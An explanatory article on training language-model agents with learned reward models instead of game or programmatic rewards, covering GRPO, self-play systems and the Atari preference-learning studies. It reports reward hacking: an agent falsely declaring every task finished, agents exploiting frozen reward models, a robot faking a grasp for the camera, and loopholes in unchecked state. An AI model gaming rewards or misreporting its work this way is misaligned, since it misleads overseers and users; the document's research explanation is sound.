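# Learned reward models in place of game rewards for training language-model agents

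## Policies, rewards and self-play: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, each attempt gets a numerical score, and training adjusts the program to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more common. The method had its best-known successes in games, because a program can play against itself as many times as the available computing power allows, and the rules determine who won. Developers now use the same method on language models that act as agents, which read a screen, click and type to carry out a person's instructions. Most such instructions come with no rules for determining whether the agent succeeded, so developers often use a second model, called a *learned reward model*, to provide the score.

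### One attempt at a task

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 152 tests for web agents on imitation websites. In one test, the agent must buy one economy ticket from Moscow to St. Petersburg on a railway website and pay for it. At each step the agent receives an observation, usually a screenshot and sometimes also the page's text, and responds with an action, such as clicking a button or typing a date. The *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model being trained.

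A policy gives each possible action a probability, so two attempts at the same ticket can go differently. One may pick the right tariff while the other gets stuck in the calendar. Training needs this variation because it favours some attempts over others.

A *trajectory* (many papers write "rollout" or "episode") is the full record of one attempt, from the first page to the final state of the site. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) writes the probability of a trajectory as the chance of the starting situation multiplied by the chance of each action under the policy and the chance of each response from the environment. Training can change only the chances of the actions. For example, no policy can book an economy seat if the railway has sold out of them. Trajectories also vary widely in length. On WebPageBench, the same Gemini model averaged about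 8 steps per task in one piece of agent software and about 132 in another.

The *reward* is the number given to an attempt or to a single step of it. For the ticket, the obvious choice is 1 if the agent bought it as asked and 0 if not. This reward carries little information, because an attempt that went wrong only at the tariff gets the same 0 as one in which the agent never found the search box, and the 0 does not show which click was the mistake.

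### Attempt, score, update

In each round of training, the policy makes some attempts, something scores them, and an update changes the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. It starts by switching the heater on and off at random and learns to turn it on when the room is cold. A language-model agent does better than random from the start, because its earlier training on text and images already lets it complete a task such as buying a ticket some of the time.

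The simplest update trains the model to imitate its successful attempts. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a web agent this way in *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, keeping only the attempts that scored 1.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, also learns from failed attempts. The policy attempts one task several times, and each attempt gets a reward. GRPO calculates each attempt's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. *OR Else* (2026) describes the advantage as positive for a score above the group's mean and negative for one below it. The update makes the actions in an above-average attempt more likely and those in a below-average attempt less likely, with a limit on how much any one update can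 gain by changing a probability.

If the agent tries for the ticket eight times and gets it three times, the average reward is 0.375. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.3 and each failure about −0.8. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets about +2.6 and the failures about −0.4 each, so a rare success changes the policy more than a common one. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives lopsided groups their extra weight. Some researchers leave out the division for that reason, but the model then learns less from hard tasks that only one attempt in the group solved.

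The calculation is the same whether or not the rewards are correct. If all eight attempts failed but the scorer misclassified one error page as a payment confirmation, that attempt would get the +2.6 advantage. The usual form of GRPO applies the advantage equally to everything the model wrote in the attempt, so the update would reinforce whatever led to the error page along with the sensible clicks before it.

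*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used this loop to train computer-use agents. For each update, the system drew 12 tasks and had the policy attempt each one 8 times, with up to 30 steps per attempt. Every attempt received +1 or −1 for its final outcome. A learned reward model also graded each step three times as +1 or −1, and the system added the average grade to the outcome reward. It then standardised these sums across attempts at the same task, separately for each step number. With this weighting, good grades for a step in a failed attempt can raise its sum to zero but no higher.

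### Two forms of self-play

In *self-play*, a model produces its own training experience. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes the older form as models competing against copies of themselves. The outcome of each game is the feedback, and the games stay hard because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. Such systems range from TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon in the 1990s, to AlphaGo. *SPADE* (2026) also lists OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which applied self-play to the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

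*SPIRAL* applies self-play to language models that play turn-based text games. According to *Stratagem* (2026), a single policy plays both sides, and the prompt specifies which side it is playing. Each player receives a reward of 1, 0 or −1 only at the end of the game, and the two rewards sum to zero. *SPIRAL* keeps a separate average reward for each game and role, because one role may have an advantage and a win from that role should count for less.

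Buying a train ticket has no opponent, so it fits the newer form of self-play rather than the contest form. In the short description of *CompassPlay* (2026), a proposer creates problems, a solver attempts them and a verifier checks the answers. The proposer and solver are often the same model with different instructions, which matches the definition of self-play in *Search Self-play* (2025), where one model plays different roles and learns from the outcomes. On a railway site, the proposer might write the task "find the cheapest morning train to Tver" and the solver would try to do it. Zhou and colleagues' system works roughly like this on real websites, but its proposer is a separate model that does not learn. That proposer writes tasks for the agent to practise, given only the name of a well-known site or a few screenshots of an obscure one.

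A proposer that learns needs its own reward. *CompassPlay* reports that a common choice is to favour tasks near the limit of the solver's ability. This makes sense under GRPO because a task that the solver always or never completes gives a group of identical rewards, which produces no update.

Rewarding the solver is harder. Among the recent systems surveyed in *Learning What to Practice* (2026), Absolute Zero sets programming tasks and runs the code to check whether a solution is correct, while Agent0 treats the answer that most of the solver's attempts agree on as correct. The proposer cannot just supply the answer with the question because, as *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) explains, proposer and solver usually start from the same model, so there is no reason to trust one over the other. The problem is worse for a ticket purchase, because its result is a change in the railway's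 records and the solver may buy the same wrong ticket in all eight attempts.

### Who or what scores the ticket

The reward has to come from something other than the agent's own claim that it finished a task. In one WebPageBench run, GPT-5.6-luna declared all 152 tasks finished but had met the conditions on only 59% of them.

A *programmatic reward* comes from a program: the rules of a game, a suite of software tests, or a script that reads the state of a website. For the ticket, Emelyanov and colleagues built an imitation railway site that records events as they happen. Their program checks for seven events: the departure city, the destination, a date, a train, the named tariff, the addition to the cart and a successful payment. An agent that meets the other six conditions but picks the wrong tariff scores 0. *EgoUseBench* (2026) compares only the final state of the site with a list of acceptable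 states, so an agent is not penalized for a mistake it corrects before the end. Both kinds of program need access that a real railway does not give to outsiders. Someone has to build the site, or at least be able to read its database, and then write the conditions for each task.

A *human rating* needs no access to the database, because a person judges the trajectory directly. The rater does need clear success criteria, since people may disagree about whether a night train or an added insurance fee is acceptable when the task is "buy a ticket". *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) pairs each test question with explicit success criteria for its human raters. They gave OpenAI's Operator agent a success rate of 68.6%, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported, and the rate was as low as 35% on Booking.com. Part of that gap may come from changes in the tasks and websites, but it is large enough to make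 any loosely specified rating suspect. Volume is also a problem, since with 12 tasks and 8 attempts at each, a person would have to review 96 trajectories before every update.

A *learned reward model* takes over the job of reviewing an agent's attempts. Some developers train one on human comparisons between attempts. Others prompt a general *vision-language model*, which accepts images and text and answers in text, to grade the attempt. A model used this way is called a *judge*, or a *success detector* if it decides only whether the agent completed the task. A success detector needs the instruction and visual evidence of the attempt, but not access to the site's records. Zhou and colleagues chose this approach because scripted checks were impractical without access to the websites' hidden state. They also assumed that models are better at checking a completed task, such as a filled shopping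 cart, than at doing the task themselves.

A judge's input limits which errors it can detect. Zhou and colleagues gave their judge the last three screenshots and the agent's final answer, and it returned 0 or 1. If an agent chose the wrong tariff five pages before the end, for example, and the confirmation page did not repeat the choice, this judge could not detect the error. The judge in *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (2026) received every screenshot and graded attempts 1 for failure, 3 for partial success and 5 for full success. To test this judge, three people graded a sample of the same trajectories on the same scale.

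*Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) gives the judge tools. The judge proposes a list of completion conditions, uses the tools to check each one in the live environment, and returns the fraction that hold. A score above 0.8 counts as success. If the judge proposed the same seven conditions as WebPageBench for the ticket, an attempt with the wrong tariff would meet six of them, score about 0.86 and pass.

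### Proxy reward and true reward

The *true reward* is the outcome that people want, and the *proxy reward* is the number that training raises. For Zhou and colleagues, the true reward is whether the agent has satisfied a real user. They treat this as hidden during training and use the judge's verdict as the proxy.

In chess, the reward hardly differs from the goal, since the player wants to win under the rules. A programmatic reward for an office or shopping task is only a proxy for the goal, though usually a close one. Emelyanov and colleagues concede that an agent could in principle trigger the required events without understanding the task. They think this is unlikely because many conditions demand exact dates and item numbers, but they have not had anyone try to cheat the test. A learned reward model is an even looser proxy. It can be wrong about attempts unlike any it was trained or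 tested on, and training tends to produce such attempts.

When a judge rejects a good attempt, the policy loses an example it could have learned from. The error compounds when the judge accepts a bad attempt, because GRPO makes that attempt more likely, the next batch contains more like it, and the judge accepts those too. The *false-positive rate*, the share of failed attempts that a judge accepts, can therefore be low when developers measure it but rise during training, even though the judge has not changed.

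*Reward over-optimisation* means training a policy so hard on a proxy reward that the reward keeps rising while the true outcome stalls or gets worse. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, even on new tasks, and the problem is what the proxy measures. The usual remedy is a penalty on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. A stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to familiar behaviour, where the reward model is more likely to be right, but also limits how much the policy can improve.

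Lambert holds that over-optimisation is unavoidable when the reward comes from a learned model instead of a game's rules. Yet Zhou and colleagues trained an agent only on a judge's verdicts about tasks that another model had made up, and it completed 33.0% of the human-written test tasks, against 22.6% for the best earlier open model. People and scripts that had played no part in the training scored the test. Lambert's claim and this result are compatible, because a learned reward can be good enough early in training and fail later. How long it remains good enough, and how it fails, vary a great deal between kinds of task.

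## Self-play when rules or programs decide success

The rules of a game define success, and they stay correct however long training runs, so games are the clearest example of what a learned reward model has to replace. Programs can check success in some other tasks, such as solving coding problems or changing records in a simulated app.

### Why self-play needs a reward

When two copies of a model play chess against each other, the recorded moves show which moves the model tends to make, but not which ones were good. Training also needs a way to judge each game, no matter how many games are played.

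The verdict enters training through the update. The simplest version is an algorithm called REINFORCE, which *SPIRAL* uses for its text games. For each attempt, the algorithm computes the gradient of the log-probability, which is the direction in which to change the weights to make that attempt more likely. It multiplies this gradient by the attempt's reward minus a baseline, usually the average reward, and averages the results over many attempts:

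update = average of (reward − baseline) × gradient of log-probability

Suppose a policy has a single weight and chooses between two opening moves, A with probability 0.25 and B with probability 0.75. Raising the weight makes A more likely. In the usual set-up, the gradient is +0.75 for A and −0.25 for B. If A always wins (+1) and B always loses (−1), the average reward is −0.5, so A scores 1.5 above average and B scores 0.5 below it. Weighted by each move's probability, the update is 0.25 × 1.5 × 0.75 + 0.75 × (−0.5) × (−0.25), or about +0.38, so the policy shifts towards A.

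Suppose every game scores +1 whatever the move. The average update is then 0.25 × 1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 1 × (−0.25) = 0, even without a baseline. The terms cancel because the probabilities must add up to 1, so the policy cannot make both moves more likely. The average is also zero if a coin toss decides the reward, but single games then push the weight up or down at random, and the policy drifts without improving.

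Real training does not follow this formula exactly, partly because GRPO's limit on each update disturbs the cancellation. *SPIRAL* cites work by Shao and colleagues (2025) on "spurious" rewards, which may strengthen habits that a model already has. In *SPIRAL*'s own test, an opponent that moved at random made the rewards partly random too, and the model's performance collapsed despite any such effect.

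A correct reward can also fail to provide a training signal. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical scores, and Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) calculate how often that happens in *Explorer-Zero*. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group score the same with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For eight attempts, this is under 1% when the policy succeeds half the time, 43% when it succeeds one time in ten, and 92% when it succeeds one time in a hundred. At the 1% success rate, the policy would need 69 attempts at each task before the chance of identical scores fell below one half. Self-play therefore needs tasks that the policy sometimes completes and sometimes fails, as well as a reward that depends on what the policy did.

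### What a two-player game supplies

In a zero-sum game, the two players' rewards always add up to zero, so two copies of a model cannot cooperate to raise both. The rules score the final position, so a player cannot improve its result by describing its play well. A copy is also an opponent of matching strength, which keeps the result uncertain. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, the variance of the result is 1 between equal players but only about 0.04 when one player wins 99% of the time.

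AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2018, learned chess, shogi and Go this way, starting from random play and without human games. A neural network suggested moves and estimated the likely result, and a search used both to look ahead. After each game, training moved the network's estimates towards the actual result and its suggestions towards the moves that the search had favoured. AlphaZero thus used a learned model to evaluate positions, but its reward came from the rules. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, contrasts this learning from scratch with language models, which start out broadly competent but may be less efficient at learning beyond that.

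*SPIRAL* trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (which uses only three cards), and a simple trading game. At each turn, the model writes its reasoning and then a move, and a program passes only the move to the game. The reasoning earns no reward of its own, so training strengthens it only when a good result follows.

*SPIRAL* keeps a separate average reward for each game and role, and subtracts it as a baseline from the reward for each result. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, a win is worth +0.6 to the first player and +1.4 to the second. Without these baselines, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters per turn to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. The game's rules were as reliable as before, so a perfect reward does not guarantee stable training.

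*SPIRAL* also tested whether training benefits from an opponent of similar strength. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, won none of its games at update 16, 37.5% at update 128 and 62.5% at update 384, but its gains levelled off once it had found strategies that beat that opponent. At the same three points, the self-play model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of its games against its own version from 16 updates earlier.

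The main result is an improvement on tasks outside the games. After 400 updates on the three games, Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without instruction training, rose from an average of 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model raised its average to 39.7%. Models with more prior training gained much less from self-play. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 60.4% to 61.8%. Self-play may therefore have drawn out abilities that the base model had but seldom used. The game results also fit this explanation. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the self-play model won 59.5% of its games, while the ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without any self-play.

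### Tasks that a program can check

Most useful work is not a contest, so other researchers have kept self-play but replaced the rules of a game with a program that checks results. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. For example, if the program sums the squares of the even numbers in a list, the input [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 20.

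The solver then has to work out the missing part. If it gets the program and the list, it must predict the output, 20. If it gets the program and the 20, it must find a list that produces 20, and any such list counts as correct. If it gets several inputs and outputs with a short description, it must write the program, which Python then tests on examples the solver has not seen.

Python computes the answer, so the proposer does not have to supply it and can be the same model as the solver. The system accepts a task only if the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky software packages and gives the same output when run twice.

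The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds. A task that the solver completes once in eight attempts gives the proposer a reward of 0.875, and one that it completes four times in eight gives 0.5. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for the hardest tasks that the solver can still sometimes do, although Zhao and colleagues describe their aim as moderate difficulty.

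A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained without human-written tasks raised its average score across coding and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6. Most of the gain came in mathematics, although the model had practised only on code. The method still depended heavily on what the model had already learned. Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 16.0 to 19.2, less than the 20.5 it reached with human-selected problems. It also occasionally wrote reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found alarming, which the check on the final answer did nothing to discourage.

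In *SPADE*, the model acts as a designer and writes a whole environment as a Python program, including the rules for how it changes and the reward function. A simple example is a word-guessing game that allows six guesses, returns feedback on each letter and gives a reward of 1 for the right word. The same model then practises in the environment.

The designer also writes a hint, and the designer's reward is the difference between the solver's results with and without it. If the solver succeeds in six of eight attempts with the hint and two of eight without, the reward is 0.5. The designer gets no reward for an impossible environment, where the hint does not help, or a trivial one, where the solver does not need it. With a 30-billion-parameter model, *SPADE* beat the best method that used a fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points across eight tests.

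This is a weaker kind of programmatic reward than using Python to compute a sum. A model wrote the reward function, and the computer runs it as written, so any mistake in the function becomes a mistake in the reward. The basic validation step discards programs that have faulty syntax or do not run, but it would not catch a game that runs without errors and rewards the wrong word.

### Explorer-Zero: recording a result as the check

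In apps and simulated households, a proposer that has only read a description of the environment cannot tell which tasks are possible. Liu, Belli and colleagues therefore have the proposer act first. It explores the environment, declares a task, carries it out and submits a final description of the task. The system saves the environment's state at the end and at any intermediate steps the proposer marks as subtasks. It then resets the environment and gives the solver only the description.

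An attempt scores 1 if it ends in the saved final state. Otherwise, it scores the fraction of subtask states it reached. For example, a task might have two subtasks, recording a shared bill in Splitwise and then adding a reminder in Todoist. A solver that records the bill but does not add the reminder scores 0.5, and one that does neither scores 0. Because failures can score differently, eight failed attempts can still produce an update. If half of all failures complete one subtask and half complete none, the chance that eight failures all score the same is under 1%, compared with 100% under all-or-nothing scoring.

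The evaluation used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps with human-written tasks and tests. A 30-billion-parameter model completed 25.15% of the tasks before training and 59.67% after self-play. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the human-annotated tasks brought it to 62.65%. The gap of about 3 points is roughly as large as the standard deviation between repeated evaluations of the self-play model, 3.1 points. It was wider in the other two environments, where the researchers used a smaller model:

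| Environment | Before training | Explorer-Zero | Training on human-annotated tasks | Self-play, then human-annotated tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AppWorld (apps) | 25.15% | 59.67% | 62.65% | 69.20% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 17.14% | 85.07% | 95.71% | 98.57% |
| ScienceWorld (science tasks) | 7.03% | 42.92% | 49.63% | 63.26% |

Self-play followed by human-annotated tasks did best everywhere, though some of that gain may come from the extra training.

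The study also compared two ways of deciding whether the solver had succeeded. In one version, the proposer wrote tasks without exploring, and the system treated the solver's most common final state as correct. This version scored 4.80% on ScienceWorld, below the untrained model. When the proposer acted in the environment and the system used the proposer's recorded final state as the check, the score was 24.70%, and adding subtasks raised it to 42.92%. Having the proposer act in the environment improved the tasks as well as the verdicts, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reward, but it does show that agreement among a model's own attempts can be a poor substitute for a real result.

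The recorded state proves that the task is possible, but if the proposer describes the task wrongly, a solver that follows the description will fail the check. In AppWorld, the check covers only apps that the proposer changed and that the description mentions, so a solver could delete a file in another app and still earn full reward. Explorer-Zero also saves only part of the human work, since people had already built AppWorld and the other environments.

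### Does SPIN do without a reward?

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, a well-known method that uses no game result, test program or reward model. It therefore seems to contradict the argument that self-play needs a reward. In each round, the current model answers prompts that already have reference answers. Training then produces a new model that gives more probability to the reference answers and less to the old model's answers. The new model writes the answers for the next round.

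In SPIN, the direction of learning comes from the reference answers. SPIN always treats the reference as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser, regardless of their quality. At the start of a round, the new model is identical to the old one, so the push away from its own answers averages to zero, for the same reason that the push from a constant reward does. Only the push towards the reference answers remains. If the old model had written those too, that push would also average to zero and the model would learn nothing. Chen and colleagues prove the related result that training settles only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the reference answers.

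SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 58.14 to 63.16 on a collection of six tests, but the gains shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 1.32 in the second and approached zero by the last. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers limits how far the method can improve a model. In their experiments, the reference answers came from a dataset of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, not from people. SPIN shows that self-play can work without a numerical reward, but the method still needs a standard from outside the model. Game results, unlike reference answers, still provide a training signal after the model catches up with its teacher.

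### How far programmatic rewards reach

Schaul gives three conditions under which a system can keep improving without new information from outside. Its feedback must be informative and match what people want, its experience must cover enough of the relevant situations, and it must have enough computing power and model capacity. He thinks the third may be a temporary obstacle, but the first two are matters of principle. A correct reward does not guarantee good coverage, because the agent may never try the behaviour that would earn it.

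Feedback is harder still, because the people who judge the system are outside it and training has to use some proxy for their judgement. Reinforcement learning can correct an agent's behaviour when the feedback is right, but it cannot correct the feedback. Schaul considers storing human preferences in a learned reward model, but objects that an agent can learn to exploit such a model and that the model performs poorly on unfamiliar data. He proposes using many narrow "language games" instead, each with its own rules and score, because it is easier to design a reliable score for one narrow game than for everything at once. Someone or something would still have to choose which games are worth playing.

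Even real games do not always provide convenient feedback. In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) studied Freeciv, an empire-building game with a running score. Across eight strategy games, the position with the higher current score led to the worse outcome in 8% to 68% of the pairs they compared. The final score is a sound reward but arrives only after many turns, so the researchers trained a language model to predict which of two positions would end better, using results from games they had replayed to the end. It chose correctly in 77.5% of the misleading pairs, compared with 26% to 34% for leading general-purpose models. With 80 turns left to play, an agent trained on its predictions gained 77% more than one trained on the final score alone. As in AlphaZero, the learned model helped because its predictions could be checked against the game's results.

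The survey *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found that most self-play studies of language models concern areas with verifiable answers, such as code and mathematics. Some researchers let a language model judge the answers instead, and Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 uses a model to set tasks and score attempts in 3D worlds.

David Silver and Richard Sutton propose a different extension in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They want agents to learn from the measured consequences of their actions instead of from human judgements made before the results are known. A person who rates a plan in advance may reject a good idea because it looks strange, and an agent trained on such ratings cannot get far beyond what its raters recognise. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, an essay critical of the proposal, cites one of their examples, a health agent that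 could observe whether a user's sleep improved.

The proposal covers tasks with very different kinds of feedback. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, Silver and Sutton date the new era from AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned by interacting with a program that checks mathematical proofs. A valid proof is what a mathematician asked for, whereas a good reading from a sleep tracker is only evidence of better health, since a sedative might produce one too. The sleep reading also takes a night, so an agent cannot make thousands of attempts in an afternoon.

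Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, criticises the proposal in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful future AI will probably learn by reinforcement, but strongly disputes that researchers already know, even in outline, how to make such agents obey people or care about their welfare. In a related post, *Foom & Doom 2*, he expects old failures to return because developers write reward functions in code rather than natural language. This is a real drawback of programmatic rewards. Code can measure hours of sleep exactly, but somebody has to anticipate that an agent could increase them with a sedative and write a rule against it. A language model given the user's request might penalise the sedative without such a rule, though it may also misjudge what happened.

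One response is to build more environments in which code can check what people care about. *SPADE* describes the supply of such environments as a growing bottleneck and cites reports that major AI companies have considered spending over $1 billion a year on them. Creating the tasks is also laborious. Liu, Belli and colleagues note that AppWorld's data took five months of human effort.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this work. Its system writes programs that inspect saved files, browser data and other internal records for 33 desktop applications, then generates 1,000 tasks with an average of about seven checks each. The checks agreed with human verdicts more closely than a language-model judge did, especially where success depended on details that screenshots do not show. Scripted checks can still be wrong or incomplete, so the system uses a language model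 to help find errors. The model examines trial runs and gives its own verdict on each criterion. When the system attributes a disagreement to the check, it revises the check's code.

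## Atari games played on a learned reward instead of the score

Atari games are convenient for testing a learned reward model because each game keeps a score. Researchers can hide the score from the agent, train it on a substitute reward, and then use the score to judge the substitute. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) did this with seven games, using a reward learned from people's choices between short clips of play. The agent played alone or against the game's built-in opponent, not against itself, but the reward served the same purpose as in self-play.

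The researchers blacked out the on-screen score, along with the enemy count in the shooting game BeamRider and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro. They also withheld the signals that a life or a game had ended, because an agent could learn from those alone to try to survive.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the policy played the game, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updated it to raise the reward predicted by the reward model. In the second, a person compared pairs of 1.7-second clips from this play and chose the better clip in each pair. In the third, the reward model trained on the choices collected so far, and the policy then trained on the improved model's predictions.

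The people were contractors, not AI experts. They played the game for five minutes and then, from each pair of clips, picked the one in which "better things happen". They could also call a tie. If they said they couldn't tell, the researchers discarded the pair. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found consistent comparisons much easier to give than consistent scores.

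The reward model is a neural network that looks at the last four frames and outputs a number. Adding up these numbers over clip A gives R(A), and the same sum for clip B gives R(B). The model's prediction of the person's choice is then:

P(person prefers A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other.

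If the rewards add up to 1.5 over clip A and 0.5 over clip B, the exponentials are about 4.48 and 1.65, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 4.48 / 6.13, or 73%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer, which is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. The gradient with respect to each sum is nearly three times as large for the less expected answer, B (0.73 against 0.27). The researchers also assumed that one answer in ten is random, so that a single misclick would not distort the model too much.

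The preference labels don't mark which moment in a clip mattered. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the preferred clips often show the ball passing the opponent's paddle, so over many comparisons the model learns to give those frames a higher reward. The predicted probability that one clip is preferred depends only on the difference between the two clips' summed rewards, so adding the same amount to both sums doesn't change it. The absolute level of the reward is therefore arbitrary, and the researchers rescaled the reward before training the policy on it.

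For each game, human raters made about 5,500 comparisons between pairs of clips. They made the first 500 from clips of an untrained policy acting at random, and the rest during training at a decreasing rate. The policy played for 50 million time steps, which would take more than 900 hours to watch, and the clips covered about 0.5% of that.

### Results against the real score

Christiano and colleagues also ran the method with a simulated annotator, a program that always chose the clip with more points. This helps separate the method's weaknesses from human annotators' mistakes.

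With 3,300 simulated labels, agents in BeamRider and Pong matched or came close to agents trained on the real score. In Seaquest and Q\*bert, they eventually came close but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but never reached the level of agents trained on the real score.

Agents trained on human labels usually performed as well as those trained on the same number of simulated labels, or slightly worse. With human labels, the agent failed to clear the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, however, the agent trained on human labels outperformed the one trained on the real score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes other cars, so it can learn little from the score, whereas the annotators rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

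The method could also teach behaviour that had no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), writing a reward function for the same trick took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to nine games. Three of them (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) require so much exploration that an agent starting from random play hardly ever scores. The researchers therefore had the agent imitate recordings of an expert player before training it on the reward model. They used up to 6,800 comparisons per game, most of them from a simulated annotator. The table compares the resulting scores with those of a similar agent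 trained on the real score. The last column shows results from a further experiment in which they stopped updating the reward model.

| Game | Score with learned reward | Score with real reward | New agent trained on a frozen reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 | no clear gain |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | no clear gain |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | no clear gain |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | much worse |
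| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | much worse |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | no clear gain |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | much worse |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | no clear gain |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | no clear gain |

The learned reward did better than the score in Pong and Private Eye and worse everywhere else, with by far the largest relative gap in Seaquest. The submarine in that game has to surface for air, but the agent never learned to surface. The researchers had replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, and the agent gained more by staying down and shooting. Comparisons also convey little about the size of a reward, because a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100. The model therefore gave too little reward for bringing divers to the surface, compared with shooting enemies.

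A low score can result from the learning algorithm rather than the reward model. Without demonstrations, the algorithm that Ibarz and colleagues used scored 1,600 in Enduro, compared with 0 for the 2017 algorithm, but only 3,000 in BeamRider, compared with 10,000.

### Frozen and continually updated reward models

Christiano and colleagues had already tried collecting all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, so the rallies went on and on. In *Learning through human feedback* (2017), Leike, Martic and Legg attribute such behaviour to situations without human feedback, where the reward model can overestimate the reward.

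For each game, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the model had already guided one agent to good play, the new agent did not do significantly better in any game. It did far worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where clear reward over-optimisation occurred and the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

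One cause was the timing of the learned rewards, which tracked the real score better over 1,000 steps than over 25. A model could therefore be roughly right about a long stretch of play but misjudge which moment earned the points. For example, if it gave some reward for approaching a key as well as for picking it up, an agent could collect more reward by stepping back and forth beside the key than by taking it.

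An agent trained with continued labelling can find the same trick as one trained on a frozen reward model, but the annotator then starts to see clips of it in the comparisons. The annotator prefers other clips, so the model lowers the reward for the trick and the agent no longer benefits from it. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen models. With continued labelling, the game score sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose, but only temporarily.

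The Atari experiments are good evidence about errors in the reward model but weaker evidence about human oversight, because most runs used a synthetic annotator with access to the true score. Human annotators made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their labels, and in some games they taught the agent a goal different from the score. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised dying, which the score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. More labels of the same kind would only have reinforced these habits.

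Annotators can also misjudge what happened, and continued labelling can't remove a reward model's error if the annotator makes the same one. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge.

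### Updating the reward model outside games

The two Atari studies showed that a few hours of human comparisons can replace the score in some games, and that a reward model that works for one agent may fail when another agent trains on it without new labels. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) brought the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to train OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. It then became standard for chat models under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

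The benefit of continued labelling depends on the task. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts, labellers preferred the model trained with a continually updated reward model 71% of the time over one trained with labels collected only on the original model's output. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a text in a cheerful style, updating made no difference. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues relied mostly on comparisons collected before reinforcement learning began, but added some from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

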